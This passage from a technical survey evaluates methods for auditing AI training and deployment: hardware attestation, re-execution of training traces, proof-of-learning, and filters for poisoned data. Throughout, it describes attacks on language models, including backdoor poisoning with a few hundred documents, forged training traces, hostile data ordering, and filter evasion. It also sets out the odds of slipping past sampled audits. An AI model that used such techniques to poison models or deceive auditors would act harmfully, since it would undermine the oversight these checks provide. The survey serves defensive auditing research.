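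Spoczynski and colleagues work for Intel, whose hardware the prototype uses. They acknowledge that attestation for GPUs was still a problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes whole files. If a program reads a large file from disk in pieces, somebody could change the file after the check and before the program uses it.

Mithril Security's AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a log of the software a computer has loaded. According to the company, AICert adds the training inputs and the finished weights to this log, which the chip then signs. In its product announcement, *AICert v1.0*, the company promises that AI providers can prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data.

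According to Mithril Security's own documentation, AICert does not check the code or data for backdoors or poisoning, so somebody still has to inspect the dataset behind the certificate's hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert as a tool for fine-tuning, and a certificate for fine-tuning does not cover the much larger body of data used to train the original model.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *TAIBOM*, using signed and linked records for data, code, weights and configuration. If someone finds a flaw in a library, the links show which models were trained or run with it. Safronov and colleagues did not measure the overhead, and they warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure". Their method assumes dataset providers and the people who sign the records are trustworthy.

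For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample of the data, which could miss a small attack. If a signature covers a random 1% of the blocks in a dataset and an attacker changes one document in each of 250 blocks, the sample has about an 8% chance of missing every change. An attacker who knows which blocks the signature covers can avoid them.

| Prototype | What the records tie together | Whom or what a reader must trust |
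|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen, Vandendriessche and colleagues | Datasets, starting model, settings, software, finished model and logs | The platform's operator and its signing key |
| Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues | The inputs, outputs and software of every step | Intel's hardware, the log's operator and whoever checks the records |
| Laminator, Duddu and colleagues | Training data, settings, model, test scores and answers | Intel's hardware, and whoever approves the datasets and measuring programs |
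| AICert, Mithril Security | Training inputs, code and finished weights | The security chip, and whoever inspects the code and data |
| TAIBOM, Safronov and colleagues | Data, code, weights and configuration | The dataset providers and everyone who signs |
| The GPU system of Chantasantitam and colleagues | Data, settings, models, questions and answers | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and the sources of the reference values |

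### Ordinary configuration control

Operators can control much of a model's environment without special hardware. They usually package a program and its libraries as a container image. If they pin the image by requesting it by hash instead of by a name such as "latest", every server runs the same version. A drift check regularly compares the running system with the approved settings and reports any difference. A deployment policy lets software or models start only if they meet conditions such as having a valid signature or an acceptable licence.

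In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. This makes attestation more useful, because a customer can build the software from published code and calculate the expected measurement. If only the operator can build it, the customer can tell from a matching measurement that the software has not changed, but cannot tell what it does.

Radanliev and colleagues, in their paper extending CycloneDX, also tested how well an environment can be rebuilt from an inventory. They recreated the software for data-analysis jobs at four research sites and reported that 98.7% of it matched. The differences came from operating-system libraries that the jobs had downloaded while running, which the original inventory did not list. In another test, three of four sites rebuilt exactly the same container, but the fourth blocked the connections needed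 to look up hashes. Pinning therefore works well only if it covers everything the program downloads.

Configuration control is good at catching unauthorised changes. If xAI's servers had loaded only prompts signed by two reviewers, the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have been much harder to make. A drift check could also have flagged the edit before users noticed the strange answers.

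A drift check is less useful when the operator approves a mistake. Anthropic itself deployed the faulty settings on its TPU servers, so a drift check would probably have passed them. Keeping every version of the settings would still help engineers find what had changed and reverse it.

### Inventories that update while a program runs

Static inventories miss software that a program loads only after it starts. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, propose building the inventory while the program runs. Their system takes one snapshot when the container starts, another after it finds the necessary libraries, and a third just before it writes the results. It merges the snapshots into one inventory and calculates a hash that covers the inventory, the user's script, the settings and the output.

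The system uses three programs, which Radanliev and colleagues call "agents", though the programs follow fixed rules and do not learn. One records the starting environment, another detects newly loaded software, and the third checks whether a known flaw matters in a given job. A flawed library may be harmless, for example, if the job never uses the affected function. The system reports problems to a human reviewer, and Radanliev and colleagues leave automatically blocking a job because of a known flaw for future work.

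The researchers switched off the three programs one at a time to test whether all were necessary. Without the program that records the starting environment, the rate of missed components rose by 14%. Without the monitor, the inventory omitted libraries that loaded late, and without the third program, reviewers received a plain list of possible flaws.

This is good evidence that the software needs monitoring while it runs. It is weaker evidence for using agents, because the researchers did not try replacing the monitor with a simple script that logs every library as it loads. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because the researchers built their list of correct answers partly by recording the program's import commands. The monitor watches those commands too, so the list and the monitor could both miss software that loads in another way.

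The test jobs were small statistical and data-processing tasks, such as a logistic regression and a merge of two tables. For machine learning, the system accepts two runs as equivalent if summary figures such as loss and accuracy agree to within a millionth. This check may be adequate for a statistical report, but not for a language model whose individual answers matter.

Radanliev and colleagues present the dynamic inventory as a way to overcome the limits of a static one, whereas Trail of Bits argued that an inventory must be used alongside other methods. The two views are closer than they seem, because the dynamic system also gets its evidence from other methods, namely monitoring, signatures, repeated runs and human review. It stores the results in an inventory format, which is convenient for an auditor because everything is in one file.

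A dynamic inventory can fill in missing facts about software and settings. Radanliev and colleagues added six fields to CycloneDX, which cover the model's hash, the source of the training data, the inference settings, the container, the privacy method and the output. None of them covers the seed or the data order, although a system that monitors the job could record both.

### The limits of a valid attestation

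An attestation identifies software and settings but does not show that they are harmless. Suppose a supplier publishes a model that misbehaves only after quantisation, and a host quantises it in a protected environment. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system would correctly report the original weights, the quantisation method and the new weights, but the quantised model would still misbehave. An auditor could at least use the report to identify exactly which version to test.

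An attestation can confirm that a developer ran a training program, but not that the program implements its method correctly. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Somebody still has to review the code to check that it does this.

An attestation report also omits anything that nobody measures. Thinking Machines got 80 different answers to one prompt, and an attestation of the server's software would have been the same for all of them because it does not cover the changing batch size. A web page that a chatbot reads before answering also affects the answer, but it appears in the report only if the software hashes it as part of the input.

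Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program for checking security protocols to confirm that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or reuse a report. They assumed that the processor and GPU work as their makers describe and are already securely connected. Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its protections, and neither their design nor that of Spoczynski and colleagues is meant to defend against such attacks.

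Signers may also need to withdraw an attestation. Even after researchers find that a dataset was poisoned, every record that depends on it still has a valid signature. Safronov and colleagues say signers would need a way to revoke such records, like the one that exists for website certificates, but have not built one.

Size is another obstacle. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch had 124 million weights and ran on one GPU, while developers train the largest language models on many thousands of GPUs. In principle, each machine could attest its own share of the data, and multiplying the hashes together would give the hash of the whole dataset. But a verifier would have to check thousands of reports and decide what to do if one machine failed or gave false results. The researchers leave that problem open.

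## Tests of re-execution: repeating parts of training and inference

An auditor who does not want to rely on a chip maker's keys can repeat part of the computation and compare the results. This check, called re-execution, works on ordinary hardware, but the developer has to keep a training trace, which is a log of the saved weights, the data batches used between saves, and the settings. The auditor needs the relevant data and code, and enough computing power to rerun a sample of the work.

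### Committing to a log before the check

Berghoff (2020), working at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, described an early version of the method in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. The developer logs the network's design, the hyperparameters, the random seeds, a hash of every training example, the examples in each batch, and the weights at regular checkpoints.

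The developer then combines the log into a hash tree by hashing each item and repeatedly hashing neighbouring pairs together until one hash, the root, is left. The developer signs the root. Any later change to the log would change the root, so the developer cannot rewrite the log undetected. To show that an item was in the log, the developer reveals the item and the few hashes that connect it to the root, about 20 for a log of a million items.

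After the developer has signed, the auditor picks some segments of the run at random. For each segment, the auditor loads the weights saved at its start, trains on the listed batches and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. Berghoff points out that this can confirm which data the developer used but not whether that data was poisoned.

Berghoff assumes a recorded run is deterministic, so re-running an honest segment gives exactly the logged weights. In practice, rounding differs between runs, so a check that required an exact match would reject many honest developers.

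### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, allowed for these differences, and most later work builds on their method. They designed it for disputes over who trained a model, and for developers who pay others to do part of their training. It works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batches, hashes of the data and the hyperparameters.
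2. The trainer encrypts this trace so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from a model with a valid trace of its own.
4. In each epoch, the verifier finds the segments in which the weights changed most and repeats them.
5. The verifier accepts the trace if every repeated segment ends close enough to the logged weights.

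How closely a repeated computation must match the original depends on the reproduction error, the small numerical difference between honest repetitions of the same computation. Jia and colleagues treat a model's weights as the coordinates of a point and measure the distance between points. The tolerance must be larger than the reproduction error, or honest traces would fail, and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models, or an unrelated model could pass.

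They tested whether there was a gap between these limits using a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. Each repetition used the same starting weights and batches as the original.

| What they repeated | Largest error, as a share of the distance between two independent models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from the logged weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
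| The whole run, with settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

Tiny differences grew over the run until the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A verifier therefore cannot check a long run of this kind by repeating it from start to finish and comparing the final weights. Repeating short segments works because each starts from the logged weights, so earlier errors do not carry over. Saving the weights once per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of a full repetition.

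Checking the starting weights prevents a simple fraud in which someone steals a finished model, trains it for a few more steps, and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. A statistical test compared each layer's weights with the distribution they should have come from. On average, it distinguished trained weights from random ones after seven training steps for the CIFAR-10 model and after one step for a larger classifier.

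Checking only the largest changes saves computation, and Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to see there. But it also makes the check predictable. Berghoff had already noted that an attacker could avoid such a rule by spreading a suspicious change over neighbouring segments. Choosing segments at random after the trainer has committed to the trace avoids this problem.

Repeating even a small sample of training steps can reveal a lot of private data. Suppose the verifier repeats 1% of the steps in every epoch and the trainer reshuffles the data each time. The chance that the verifier sees a particular example at least once in 200 epochs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer might therefore agree to a check only if it runs on isolated machines that both sides trust.

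Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that later researchers produced false traces that passed the check with less computation than honest training requires.

### Data forging: one model, two datasets

A trace can also be false even though its saved weights are genuine. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines developers who must remove someone's data from a model, as European privacy law can require. The reliable way is to retrain without that data, which takes a lot of computation. A dishonest developer could instead keep the model and change the trace, replacing every batch that contains the person's data with another batch that produces almost the same step.

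Data forging replaces a training batch with different examples that produce nearly the same update. It is possible because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. In a model with one weight, a batch of two examples with gradients 1 and 5 has an average of 3, and so does a batch with gradients 2 and 4, so both move the weight by the same amount. In a real network, the replacement has to match the average for every weight. Larger batches make this easier because averages over many examples vary less. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the typical gap between the averages of two batches.

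Thudi and colleagues prove that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero if the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. Almost any dataset then has a larger version that the developer could replace in the trace with one that shares none of its examples. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the trace can prove that a developer did not use a particular example, so the auditor has to verify how the developer ran the training.

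A simple forging method, tested on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, drew many random batches without the unwanted example and kept the batch whose training step was closest to the original. The distance between the forged and original weights was below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000 images.

Whether such a forgery would pass depends on how large honest errors are. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured them by repeating each logged step ten times. These are the largest errors they found for a similar digit-reading network:

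| Precision and hardware | Largest reproduction error |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, same type of GPU | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit, different type of GPU | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit with deterministic settings, same type of GPU | 0 |
| 32-bit with deterministic settings, different type of GPU | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed precision with FP16 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed precision with BF16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Honest repetition on the same type of GPU also gave an error of about 10⁻⁸ for batches of 1,000, so the error of the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues was roughly 100 times larger. The gap was wider when Suliman and colleagues ran published forging methods on their own traces. If the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forgery error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit or FP16 training, and about 100 times in BF16.

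Replacing a single example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. With one example replaced in a batch of 100, the forgery's error in BF16 training ranged from no larger than honest noise to about ten times larger. In 32-bit training, it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest noise. Forging worked best on examples that the model had already learned well, because their gradients are very small and contribute little to the average. But an example normally appears once per epoch, so the developer has to replace it in every epoch, including the early ones.

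These results give good reason to think that an informed auditor would catch the known methods on small networks. They are less reassuring for large language models. Developers often train those models in BF16 and with very large batches, and the model may see a document only once. All three conditions make it easier to hide one document. Suliman and colleagues tested networks with at most 5.7 million weights, so they did not measure how much easier.

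Choosing the tolerance is also hard. In one of their examples, an auditor measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on one type of GPU and uses that as the tolerance. An honest developer who trained on another type could exceed it by a factor of 100. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would avoid the false accusation but also accept forgeries as good as the best by Thudi and colleagues. The auditor should therefore measure the error on the hardware the developer used.

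An exact forgery would pass at any tolerance that honest traces can pass. Suliman and colleagues prove that exact forgeries are impossible for ordinary fully connected networks when each batch has one example. They also prove that infinitely many can exist if the inputs may be any real numbers, but this proof requires a batch with more examples than the first hidden layer has units.

For a network with eight hidden units, they altered 32 images of digits and matched the original step to within about 10⁻⁷. But real image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the altered images need not follow that rule. Nobody has an efficient way to find forgeries that follow it. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the search is infeasible even for very simple models.

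Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the problem by calculating how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain conditions on the model, the volume of data points that match a given gradient to within ε is at most of order

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10 billion. They argue that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which an auditor could find with statistical tests.

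The result rules out finding a replacement by luck, but a forger would search deliberately. Dixit and colleagues also show that a replacement can differ greatly from the original example and still leave the final model almost unchanged. This supports their argument that forged data may look odd. It also means that an auditor who looked only for near-copies of the deleted example would miss such a replacement.

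### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues combined re-execution with a statistical test in SciCheck, a system for scientists to verify each other's training runs. Before training, a scientist posts a "blueprint" to a ledger, a shared record that participants can add to but not rewrite. The blueprint fixes the dataset, network design, hyperparameters and procedure. After every epoch, the scientist combines that epoch's checkpoints and batch order into a hash tree and posts the root. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model from the same blueprint.

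The statistical layer uses numbers that the scientist reports for every batch, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. An anomaly detector, which is itself a neural network trained on the verifier's run, looks for unusual steps. A second check looks for stretches that repeat an earlier epoch, and a third measures the "effective signal", which is high when the entries of a gradient mostly point the same way:

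effective signal = (mean of the gradient's entries)² ÷ (mean of their squares)

This third check is good at detecting one kind of sabotage, reversing the sign of randomly chosen entries. Reversing a share s of them leaves their squares unchanged but shrinks the mean to about 1 − 2s of its former value, so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of what it was. Reversing 10% leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The verifier rejects a run with less than 40% of the reference run's signal, a threshold that in the experiments corresponded to reversing about 14–18% of the entries.

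The second layer is a spot-check in which the verifier samples ten segments of 50 steps each, repeats them with the batches in the order the scientist committed to, and divides each segment's error by the distance the weights moved during that segment. The tolerance is usually ten times the largest error the verifier found when repeating segments of the reference run.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 2,700 training runs, of which 1,080 were controls that varied how the verifier trained. The networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished photographs of cats from those of dogs, and one learned to compress and restore images of handwritten digits. Some runs were honest. In others, the scientist reversed the signs of 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient entries, corrupted that share of the data, or fabricated that share of the steps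 at the end of the run.

They scored the results with F1, which is 1 if a system rejects every dishonest run and no honest ones. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40 in this experiment. The table covers the main experiment of 1,620 runs.

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Dishonest runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
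| Handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% |

SciCheck rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted data. The only faulty runs it accepted were fabricated ones. When the scientist had made up 10% of the steps, it accepted 31–47% of the runs, depending on the network. At 30%, it accepted 2–4%, and at 50%, it accepted none.

The spot-check did almost all the work:

| Type of cheating | Statistical layer | Spot-check |
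|---|---|---|
| 10% of signs reversed | Signal check caught 29% for cats and dogs, none for the other two networks | Caught all |
| 30% or 50% of signs reversed | Caught all | Caught all |
| Corrupted data | Anomaly detector rejected almost none at its original setting | Caught all |
| 10% of steps fabricated | No better than guessing | Caught 51–69% |
| 50% of steps fabricated | No better than guessing | Caught all |

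On two of the three networks, the spot-check alone scored the same as the full system. On the cats and dogs network, it scored slightly higher alone (0.922 against 0.906) because the signal check had rejected some honest runs. With settings tuned for each network, the statistical layer alone scored 0.43–0.61, but it rejected 5–10% of honest runs when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to new runs.

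The fabricated runs got past the statistical layer because the scientist had copied real statistics from earlier in the run and added a little noise. Since the scientist reports the statistics, a dishonest one could more simply submit those of a separate honest run.

Verification took 1.5–2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again. The verifier's reference run took up most of that time, while repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier who relied on the spot-check alone could probably avoid much of the computation, but would still have to repeat some honest segments to set the tolerance. Posting a root after every epoch let the scientist delete most checkpoints early, which cut storage by a factor of 5–17.

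The tolerance was a problem for the cats and dogs network, whose calculations did not repeat exactly on a GPU. Some verifiers had tolerances as high as 0.84, so a repeated segment could miss by 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. In one fabricated run, the verifier picked the segment in which the scientist had stopped training. The first 35 of its 50 steps were real, and the run passed because the error, 0.58, was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

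Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger, and they did not test forgers who design a trace to pass re-execution. The verifier they describe also does not check that the segments form one continuous run leading to the finished model, so a cheat could pair the segments of an honest run with the weights from a different run. A full version would need to close this gap, which it could do by comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with that of the finished model.

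### How much a sample can catch

If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A false trace passes only if all k draws miss, and each draw misses with probability 1 − s. The middle column below applies the formula to 60 segments, and the last column gives the number of segments needed for a 95% chance of catching the false trace.

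| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching it with 60 segments | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The formula does not include the total length of the run, so checking sixty segments tests a run of a million segments as well as a run of a thousand, provided the same share is false. This makes sampling attractive for large models. But an attacker who needs only a fixed number of false segments benefits from a longer run, because they become a smaller share of it. Berghoff gives the example of a run in which five of 2,500 segments are false. An auditor who checks 50 segments will miss all five false ones about 90% of the time.

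A backdoor may need very few poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 were enough for models with up to 13 billion weights. Suppose a developer leaves 250 poisoned documents out of the trace of a run with 10,000 segments. If each document is in a different segment, 2.5% of the segments are false, and 60 draws will include at least one false segment about 78% of the time. If all the documents are in the same segment, the chance is only 0.6%. Even re-executing a false segment may not reveal the omission, since one missing document in a very large batch might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

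The formula also assumes that the developer does not know which segments the auditor will check. In SciCheck, the verifier could announce some of the draws after each epoch so that the scientist could delete the other checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues point out that once the verifier had announced all ten draws, the scientist would know that the rest of the run would go unchecked. They suggest selecting each segment independently, so that the scientist cannot use earlier draws to predict later ones.

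A segment can also hide extra training. Berghoff describes an attacker who logs a normal number of steps for one segment but trains for many more, all on poisoned data. The auditor would discover this by repeating that segment, but it would be only one false segment among thousands in the trace.

Choi and colleagues developed a test that takes less computation and that an auditor can apply to every segment. It relies on the tendency of language models to do better on text they were just trained on. The auditor takes a small sample of the data listed for a segment and measures how much the model improved on each item during that segment, then does the same for text that was not used in training. If the developer trained on the listed data, the model should have improved more on that data than on the unused text.

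The auditor can also use the test to estimate how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The auditor finds the level of improvement that 10% of the unused texts fall below. If only 2% of the listed texts fall below it, then at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of them were missing from training. Choi and colleagues saw the effect in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and their checks can require as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing. They acknowledge that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples.

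### A hostile data order passes re-execution

Re-execution can show that a developer followed the logged data order, but not that the order was harmless. In the example with two batches and one weight, training on A and then B takes the weight from 0 to −0.34, while the opposite order takes it to −0.26. Suppose a developer wants the lower value, puts A first and logs this truthfully. An auditor who repeats the training from the same starting weight and in the logged order also gets −0.34, so the error is zero.

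The same would happen with the data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, as long as the trace listed the batches the model actually received. This follows from how re-execution works, not from an experiment. Jia and colleagues' verifier uses the batches in the trace, and SciCheck's verifier uses the committed order, so both would reproduce the attack exactly, and taking more samples would not help.

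The auditor therefore also needs to check where the order came from. It should follow from a random seed that the parties fixed before training and the trainer did not choose. A trainer who picks the seed can try many and keep the most useful. If one order in 1,000 has a property the trainer wants, trying 1,000 seeds gives a 63% chance of finding one. This search could produce a modest bias, like the differences in error rates between women and men that Ganesh and colleagues found across ordinary random orders, but it would almost never produce an extreme order, such as one sorted by loss.

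The parties also have to fix the dataset, including the position of every example, before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, a trainer who learns that the program will read position 3, then 1, then 2 can make the model see examples A, B and C in that order by storing them as B, C, A. The seed and the shuffling program would be genuine, but the trainer would have chosen the order.

In a sound procedure, the developer would first publish hashes of the dataset and the shuffling code. The auditor or a public source of randomness would then supply the seed. After training, the auditor could run the shuffling code and compare its output with every batch in the trace. This check requires no retraining, so it can cover the whole run. Re-executing a sample of segments would then test whether the developer had trained on the batches in that order.

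The procedure should also record abandoned runs, because a developer could otherwise keep asking for new seeds until one gave the desired result. SciCheck's ledger keeps every attempt, including rejected ones, which would reveal repeated requests. Some developers choose part of the data order deliberately, for example by saving their best data for the end. They could publish the stages in advance and use the seed only to shuffle the data within each stage.

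Fixing the order also stops a forger from replacing a batch with another that has a similar gradient, because the seed determines every batch. Choi and colleagues therefore argue that committing to the data order in advance rules out the known forging attacks. They also want the starting weights generated from a fixed seed, because statistical tests of whether weights look random are too loose to stop a trainer from choosing a convenient starting point.

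A developer could still log the correct order and secretly use another for a short time. Shumailov and colleagues found that a hostile order in a single epoch could have a lasting effect on accuracy. One epoch in a hundred is 1% of the run, so an auditor who checked 60 randomly drawn segments would have a 45% chance of including one from that epoch. Detection also depends on the audit's tolerance for error. If the trainer in the two-batch example logged B first but used A first, the auditor would get −0.26 instead of −0.34. That difference is about 31% of the distance the weight moved in the auditor's run, so it would fail a strict tolerance but pass some of the loose ones in the SciCheck experiments.

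### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could let an auditor check every training step without repeating any of them. The developer trains the model and also produces a short proof that each step followed the agreed program. Checking the proof takes far less work than the training. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing about the data or weights except that the training followed the program.

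Such proofs work because checking an answer can be much easier than calculating it. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which the computer combines two tables of numbers into a third. Suppose a developer says that A × B = C:

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| C | 4, 4 | 10, 8 |

The auditor picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 2, and uses them to reduce each table to a short list. Applying B to 1 and 2 gives 2 and 5, and applying A to that result gives 12 and 26. Applying C directly to 1 and 2 also gives 12 and 26, so the answer passes. If the developer had written 5 instead of 4 as the second number in C, the direct calculation would have given 14 and 26, and the auditor would have noticed. For tables with n rows and n columns, the check takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication.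 An incorrect table can pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the auditor picks the random numbers from a large range.

A full proof also has to cover the other operations in each step and connect the steps to one another. The developer has to replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers in a fixed range, because proof systems need exact arithmetic. This removes the need for a tolerance, so a forger could not pass off discrepancies as rounding errors.

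The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In 2023, Choi and colleagues called such methods "impractically slow" for this purpose and used sampling and statistical tests instead. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length of one by Jia and colleagues, would take more than two years.

A proof can also confirm only the statement that the auditor asks for. If that statement is that the developer trained on a dataset in some order, a maliciously chosen order satisfies it. The auditor would have to ask for proof that the order came from the agreed seed.

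### Recomputing a model's answers

Re-execution can also test whether a host is using the model it advertises. The auditor needs a trusted reference copy of the weights, the exact prompt, the answer and the runtime configuration. The test is easiest for open-weight models. If the weights are secret, the developer would have to give the auditor access or run the check on machines that both trust.

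The auditor can check the host's answer without generating it again, by running the complete text through the model in a single pass and calculating how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. This is usually faster than generating one token at a time. Because the auditor feeds in the host's own answer, the predictions being compared always follow the same preceding text, so a small rounding difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

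If a host runs the declared model at temperature zero, nearly every token it returns should be the one the auditor's copy ranks as most probable, except where two candidates are almost tied. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes the top token once in 500 tokens, while a substituted model disagrees once in 20. In 1,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about two mismatches from an honest host and 50 from a dishonest one. A lightly quantised copy would disagree less often than a different model, so it would be harder to detect.

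At higher temperatures, an honest host often picks a token other than the most probable one, so a mismatch with the most probable token is weak evidence of dishonesty. If the host records the random seed for each answer, the auditor can repeat the random choice too. The host should not be able to choose the seed after seeing the possible answers, for the same reason that a trainer should not choose the seed for the data order.

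Checking individual answers has an advantage over the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues, which becomes much weaker when a host substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. If the host does this for 10% of requests, an auditor who recomputes 60 randomly chosen answers has a 99.8% chance of checking at least one from the cheaper model. But checking it helps only if a single answer is long enough to tell the two models apart and the host cannot predict which answers the auditor will check.

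The auditor also has to use the host's settings, including the numeric format and the system prompt. If the host reports the wrong settings, an answer from the correct model may look as if it came from a different one. With the correct settings, a match shows that the answer is consistent with the reference weights, but it would also match if those weights contained a backdoor.

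## Tests of anomaly detection in data, weights and outputs

Re-execution requires the developer to keep and share logs. An auditor can sometimes look for anomalies without them by measuring a property of the data, weights or outputs and comparing it with a normal range. Trail of Bits recommended this to the US Army in 2024. Later tests show that the results depend heavily on the kind of tampering and on what the auditor treats as normal.

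### Screening text before training

Developers already clean web text before training on it. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, checks the language, applies rules about length and repetition, and removes near-duplicates. These filters target poor writing, so well-written poisoned text has a good chance of passing.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages, and 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived text extraction. The remaining filters passed 5.5% of the pages with inserted comments and 7.2% of those with natural ones, so they barely distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted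 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage.

Some people already feed faulty text to AI companies' crawlers on purpose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. In a sample they checked by hand, 66.5% of the code files had a defect such as broken logic or a misused function. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public pipeline for cleaning training code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub.

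Another test used text from crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters checked the format of a document but not whether it was correct. Language models were not a good substitute for human checkers either. Six of them agreed only weakly to moderately with the human labels on Poison Fountain's output, while the human checkers agreed with each other almost perfectly.

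An outlier filter flags examples that differ from the rest. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a filter for high perplexity caught between 0% and 2.8% of poisoned examples on three datasets, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The filter caught so few because the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones.

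A filter for high loss failed for the same reason. After two epochs of training, nearly every poisoned example in two of the datasets had a lower loss than every clean example. A filter for unusually low loss would have separated them almost perfectly, but the defender would have had to know to look for low loss. Flagging both extremes would avoid having to guess the direction, but it would also raise more false alarms.

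More elaborate detectors have also missed poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a set of maths problems containing 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most configurations of three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive defences that examine the whole dataset.

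Screening can also remove a lot of good data. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for image-caption pairs discarded 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset when none of the data was poisoned. The filter discarded 20% of an unpoisoned mixture of sources, perhaps because a mixture has no single normal range.

### A few hundred documents among a billion

Suppose a training set has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about ten million documents, including 225 poisoned ones. A person reading the flagged documents would find about one poisoned document in every 44,000.

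The developer can instead discard all ten million flagged documents without reading them. This would remove 1% of the data and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A data filter can therefore be useful even when nearly all its alarms are false. However, real filters have often caught far fewer than 90% of poisoned examples, and an attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% of them can plant ten times as many documents.

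Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from less natural text, including the kind Souly and colleagues used in their main experiment to teach a model to produce gibberish. About two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose survived. The 250-document result may therefore overstate the danger from gibberish to a developer who rewrites its data, but rewriting gives less protection against poison that reads like an ordinary opinion.

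### Signs of a hostile data order

Content screening cannot detect a data-order attack, because every example is genuine and a filter that checks each one separately gives the same results in any order. The auditor has to look at how the data changes during training.

An unusual balance of categories in a batch is one possible sign of an attack. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures should contain about ten from each of the ten categories, typically give or take three. Counting the labels in each batch would therefore have exposed the attack in which Shumailov and colleagues filled every batch from a single category.

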